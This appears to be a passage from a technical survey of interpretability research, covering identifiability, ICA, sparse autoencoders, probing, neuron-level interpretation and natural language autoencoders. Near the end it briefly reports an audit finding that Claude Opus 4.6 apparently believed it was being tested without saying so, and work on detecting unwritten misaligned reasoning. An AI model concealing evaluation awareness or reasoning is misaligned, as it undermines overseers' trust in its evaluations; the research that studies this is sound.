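Most of these theorems assume independent factors, but real factors often influence each other. The goal of causal representation learning is to recover the hidden factors and a graph of which ones cause which. Simon and colleagues mention altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, although a heated room can be warm at any altitude.

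Suppose that altitude a is standard normal and temperature is t = −0.8a + 0.6e, where e is standard normal noise independent of a. The same data also fit a = −0.8t + 0.6e′, where e′ is standard normal noise independent of t and temperature determines altitude. Even someone who had already identified both factors couldn't tell from these data which one causes the other. Interventions can show this, because heating the air leaves the altitude unchanged, while climbing a mountain changes both.

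Interventions can also help researchers find the factors, since changing one factor from outside reveals its effects on the data. Locatello, Poole and colleagues describe their pairs as interventions on a random subset of factors, although their factors don't influence each other. How much of the causal graph researchers can recover depends on the available interventions. Simon and colleagues write that, by a result of Xi and colleagues, their kind of model can only narrow the graph down to a group of graphs that imply the same independences. A few interventions might then be enough to determine the remaining arrows.

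An experimenter knows when an intervention took place, but doesn't always know whether it changed only the intended factor. A drug meant to block one protein may also affect others. Simon and colleagues argue that many applications don't need the causal graph. They would recover the factors first and look for causes later, if necessary. Hair length and gender, for example, are clearly distinct and correlated, but it isn't obvious what causal link to draw between them.

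### What training determines about a classifier or language model

Classifiers and language models learn to predict labels or tokens, so nothing requires their hidden states to match the factors that generated the data. But under some conditions, their predictions determine their last hidden state up to a linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for models of the form

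p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last hidden state for input x, g(y) is the output layer's vector for the label or token y, and the sum runs over all possible labels y′. BERT and GPT-3 have this form.

Suppose that two such networks give every label the same probability on every input. For any two labels A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

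(g(A) − g(B))·f(x),

so this number must also be the same in both networks. Each pair of labels gives one linear equation relating the two hidden states. If the hidden states have d coordinates, d suitable pairs give enough equations to solve for one hidden state in terms of the other, and the result is f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

The pairs are suitable if the differences between their output vectors are linearly independent in both networks, which requires at least d + 1 labels. A language model with 768 coordinates and tens of thousands of tokens has more than enough labels. ResNet-50 has too few, since its last hidden state has 2,048 coordinates and it has only 1,000 categories.

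Such a map doesn't change the best accuracy a linear probe can reach, so when the theorem applies, probes can decode a concept equally well from either network's last hidden states. But the concept may have its own axis in one network and be spread over hundreds of axes in the other.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, describes what can happen without such a condition. If a hidden state gains an extra coordinate that encodes any property of the input but has zero weight in everything that follows, the network's predictions stay the same, but a probe can read the property perfectly. The condition of Roeder and colleagues rules this out at the last layer, because output vectors that all give a coordinate zero weight can't have d linearly independent differences. It doesn't rule this out at earlier layers, so two networks with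 identical predictions can give different probing results there.

In practice, two training runs never produce exactly the same predictions. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nielsen and colleagues showing that even a small KL divergence between two models' predictions doesn't guarantee similar last hidden states.

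### Stable axes and true factors

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that generated the data. If a method learned the mixed code for size and colour in every run, the representation would be statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable, because its axes would not match size and colour.

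Their first theorem covers hidden states that the rest of the network processes nonlinearly. Suppose that the later layers change small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, and that two trained networks have the same outputs. Their hidden states then match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This error shrinks as the later layers stretch or compress the space less.

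Linear ICA can often remove the remaining rotation. It rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from normally distributed as possible. This works because mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves. In the aligned code for size and colour, the average fourth power of each coordinate is 1. In the mixed code it is 2, and for a standard normal variable it is 3. ICA can therefore find the aligned code without labels. If the factors were normally distributed, the value would be 3 for every rotation, and ICA could not identify the right one.

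Nelson and colleagues tested how well this works on pairs of separately trained networks. For two Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the average distance between matching hidden states was 0.219 of the space's diameter after the best reordering of the axes. The best rotation reduced the distance to 0.150 and the best linear map to 0.131, but finding either one required pairs of matching hidden states from the two models. ICA, applied to each model separately, reduced the distance to 0.202, which is a quarter of the best rotation's improvement. For two ResNet-18 classifiers, ICA achieved 40% of the best rotation's improvement.

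Matching the true factors requires further assumptions. The factors must be independent and not normally distributed, the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly, and the process that generates the data must roughly preserve distances. Sliding a white square across a black image meets the last condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, the steps become uneven, because moving a larger square changes more pixels.

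If these assumptions hold, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA should be enough for disentanglement. Nelson and colleagues compared this combination with specialised models on four datasets, including real photographs from MPI3D and computer-rendered rooms in Falcor3D and Isaac3D. The first five columns of scores are for modularity (InfoM), and the last two are averages for explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC):

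| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average InfoM | Average InfoE | Average InfoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, ICA raised modularity from 0.34 to 0.79, while explicitness, the score based on linear probes, was 0.99 both with and without it. The autoencoder had already made the factors linearly readable, and ICA mainly improved the axes.

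ICA made almost no difference to modularity on the real photographs, and the specialised models had better compactness on average. The comparison leaves out the quantised autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues, which had higher modularity on Shapes3D. The researchers used the true factors to choose each method's settings, so the scores show the methods at their best.

In a more practical test, Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene was disabled, and tested them on batches of images not used in training. For the gene MTOR, the average AUROC was 0.663 with the original coordinates, 0.690 after rescaling them to have equal variance, and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation of the rescaled coordinates gave only 0.679. The choice of axes could affect these results because the classifiers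 were decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time.

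## Finding interpretable axes in a network that is already trained

ICA can rotate the axes of a trained network, but it can't produce more axes than the hidden state has coordinates. A network in superposition has more features than coordinates, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Since 2023, much of the work on language models has therefore involved looking for more directions than the hidden state has coordinates. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this search was largely unnecessary, because the network's neurons are already easy to interpret.

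### More features than axes

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show how superposition can arise. Each one compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter hidden state h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = r(Wᵀh + b),

where r turns negative numbers into zero. If most features are present in most inputs, training gives the most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. If features are rare, the network keeps more of them and lets their directions overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, describes a version with 400 features and only 30 neurons.

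The pentagon, in which five features share two dimensions, shows why rarity matters. Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and suppose that only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. The readouts along the five directions are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

A b of −0.31 removes the two false positives, and r removes the negative values. Only feature 1 remains, at 0.69, and slightly longer directions (with b adjusted to match) can bring it back to 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the readouts are

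0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50,

and after the same correction only feature 2 remains, which is absent from the input. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, a given pair appears together in one input in 10,000, so the network can afford such errors.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition is one possible cause, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. For example, the features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the mixed code, and a rotation would then be enough to align them.

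### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions. It rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the hidden state has coordinates:

f = r(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one direction, and the matching entry of f is its strength. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

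The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second favours using few directions. The columns of W_dec need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and f smaller.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every active feature. If a hidden state contains a single direction with strength x, and the autoencoder estimates that strength as f, the loss is (x − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = x − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore misses features weaker than λ/2. Top-K autoencoders avoid this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero.

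The resulting features have no names, so a person or a language model looks at the texts on which each feature is most active and proposes a label. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can predict a feature's activity well and still describe only something correlated with what the feature does.

In 2023, sparse autoencoders became a popular way to find interpretable features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for humans to understand. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and found thousands of features, many of them much easier to interpret than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) reported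 similar success with the hidden states of small Pythia models.

Changing learned features can also change a model's answer in the expected way. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". These features came from a related tool, a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the computation of the network's layers rather than its hidden states.

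But early autoencoders lost a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's hidden states with the best available reconstructions reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

### Feature splitting

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three narrower features in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting. No dictionary size is obviously the right one, so we can't use an autoencoder to determine how many features a network has.

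Sparsity can even favour the wrong features, as the size and colour example shows. In the aligned code, a large red object has the hidden state (1, 1). A dictionary with separate directions for "large", (1, 0), and "red", (0, 1), uses both at strength 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary with a single direction for "large red", (1, 1)/√2, uses it at strength √2, so the penalty is proportional to 1.41. Both reconstruct the object perfectly. Training would therefore favour one feature for each of the four kinds of object, and none of these features would stand for size or colour alone. The mixed code gives the same result, because the dictionary can rotate with the hidden states.

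This happens because every object has both a size and a colour. Sparsity is more useful for finding factors that are absent from most inputs and rarely occur together. The dictionary in the example also has four features for only two factors in two dimensions, so finding more features than dimensions is not by itself evidence of superposition.

### Comparing autoencoders with probes

A k-sparse probe, which is a linear probe that uses at most k coordinates, can test whether a concept has its own axis. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied such probes to language models' neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. To choose the coordinates, a researcher can take the k whose averages differ most between the classes, or fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute weights and keep the k coordinates with the largest absolute weights.

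The best accuracy of a k-sparse probe depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of an ordinary probe. With k = 1, a probe for size is right every time in the aligned code but only three times out of four in the mixed code. If an autoencoder has found good axes, a probe restricted to a few of its features should do well.

Better axes could also make ordinary probing easier, for example when labels are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, including with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on autoencoder features performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results.

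*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma models. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, prompting was best for steering, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. The concepts came from automatic labels for autoencoder features, so inaccurate labels may explain part of the autoencoders' poor results. Arad and colleagues, cited by Mueller and colleagues, found that autoencoders steer well if researchers pick the features that control a concept in the output, which are almost never the ones that detect it in the input.

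These comparisons favour probes for concepts that researchers can already name and label. An autoencoder may still help find concepts that nobody thought to look for, a use that neither benchmark measured.

### Four concepts in the same sentences

Most of these tests examine one concept at a time, so they can't show whether a feature for one concept also affects others. To find out, Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers could also make positive sentiment more common in science sentences, up to a perfect correlation.

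Researchers trained probes and several kinds of autoencoder on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from differences between the model's hidden states for two sentences, much like the earlier methods that learned from pairs of images.

Probes identified the concepts considerably better than autoencoders did until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.9. The probes' performance was stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. The sparse shift autoencoder started lower but, as its theory predicts, stayed stable even at a correlation of 1. Autoencoders that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on these sentences. Someone with enough varied text may therefore not need a special dataset to find a concept.

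The autoencoders had high disentanglement scores but low completeness. Most features depended on only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. To measure how many, the researchers trained k-sparse probes on the features. For most autoencoders, the probes' performance levelled off at around ten features, although the concepts were simple. For the standard kind with the penalty on Σ fᵢ, performance was still improving beyond that. Roughly half of that autoencoder's features were active at a time in these experiments, so it wasn't very sparse.

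For the steering test, the researchers took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the last layer then measured the change in every concept. Selectivity is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all the values of the other three concepts. Independence has the same numerator, but divides by the changes that the other concepts' features cause in this value. The table gives averages:

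| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

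A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is roughly half as large as the intended effect. For the best result in the table, 0.84, it is about 15% as large. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may exaggerate the side effects, since later layers do not normally receive such a hidden state. Still, the disentanglement scores did not indicate that the side effects would be this large. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output, which should address the objection from Arad's work, made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

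When the researchers steered with two features at once, the change was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering with each one alone (R² of at least 0.98). So the side effects come from the individual features, not from interference between them. In principle, someone could measure a feature's side effects and cancel them by steering with other features at the same time.

The failure of selective steering is more worrying because it occurred with only four concepts in artificial sentences, which are far simpler than ordinary text. However, the figure of ten features per concept may not apply to other concepts or larger dictionaries.

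### The case for studying neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the typical neuron in Bricken's study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and only about 1.7% of neurons were rated interpretable in an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI.

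Much of the disagreement is about why different things share a neuron. According to the superposition account, a network that runs out of neurons combines unrelated concepts because they rarely interfere. Cammarata thinks a neuron usually grows from one concept into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

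Cammarata also reinterprets the early evidence from image classifiers. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were interpretable, but 99–100% were in a network with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. In a well-known circuit that Cammarata helped discover, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing the car feature there.

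The 90% figure is a rough estimate from preliminary audits. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations count and on what counts as one job. People can also easily find a connection between two concepts after the fact, so "related" needs a stricter test than a plausible story. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* notes that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning. For example, a neuron might respond to a coherent set of inputs but have several effects on the output. The figures from 2023 and 2026 come from different models, tools and criteria, so they don't measure how much neurons have changed.

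In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in ways that depend less on judgement. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Replacing a removed neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage.

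Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's subject. The simulation is a stricter test, but it covers only strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings would also hold for nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations like these.

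Work before Goodfire's also supports using neurons. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

Part of the confusion about neurons comes from treating their inputs and outputs as the same thing. In many current language models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·h) · (u·h)

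and adds a·w to the hidden state. The SiLU function is close to zero for very negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so g acts as a gate. The vectors g and u determine what the neuron responds to, and w determines what it writes. When the gate is open, the sign of u·h decides whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it.

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still promote the same concept each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the token "John" for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John".

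Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret neurons' outputs. Anthropic describes the J-lens as a linear map computed by averaging, over many token positions, how small changes in a hidden state affect later computation. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Because an average can hide effects that occur only in particular contexts, the lens may miss some of what a neuron does, so they also switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers.

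In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They selected neurons without training anything and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Labels also helped most with detection in the work on autoencoders.

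A network can have interpretable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the vector that all the layers share, but not among the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. On this view, these vectors already form a dictionary with many more directions than the residual stream has axes, and researchers may not need to train another one.

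### Larger models use more neurons per token

Even if every neuron has one job, an explanation may involve too many of them to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

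| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

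The reply also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested looks less sparse when the count includes an always-on expert, which they had left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all neurons together lowers this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts.

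These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one function, because the study counted neurons without interpreting them. They do show that a complete explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, and 286,000 descriptions per token are too many for a person to read. A fixed percentage of loss is also an imperfect measure because, as Bushnaq argued about autoencoders, a small rise in loss can cancel the gains from a large amount of training in a model that already predicts well.

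### Describing a hidden state in words

Natural language autoencoders do without a fixed list of axes altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May. They work as follows:

1. A copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state h in place of a word vector and writes a short description.
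2. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state. Its output is ĥ.
3. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a better reconstruction.

Training requires no human labels, but the loss alone doesn't require readable English. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. According to Šekrst and Geld, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance in three Claude models.

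Editing a description can also steer the model. When Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed hidden states from both versions and added the difference to the model's own hidden state. The line then ended on "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a hidden state well enough to reconstruct it without describing it correctly. The reconstructor is a copy of the network's own layers, so it could recompute the hidden state from a description that only repeated the input text and explained nothing. They also question a finding from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested without saying so. Other experiments supported the finding, but Šekrst and Geld argue that a hidden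 state encoding "this prompt looks artificial" would have given the same results. Probes for truth have the same problem when truth always coincides with another property in the data.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested descriptions of Qwen3-8B's hidden states on questions with known answers. The model had to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better when it read the descriptions than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model could not readily state.

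They were less useful for explaining behaviour. In another test, a judge had to tell from a description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after 100 of 500 training steps, and better designs didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

Longer training improved reconstruction but made some descriptions worse. They became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to indicate a book's period. This supports the objection that reconstruction and explanation are different goals. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for the last 50 steps made the descriptions more accurate, but doing this throughout training made them vague.

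### The shift away from full decomposition

Two of the groups that worked on breaking networks down into interpretable parts have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change in Anthropic's team, which had mainly aimed to understand networks fully through their components. That team now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less about how they reached an answer.
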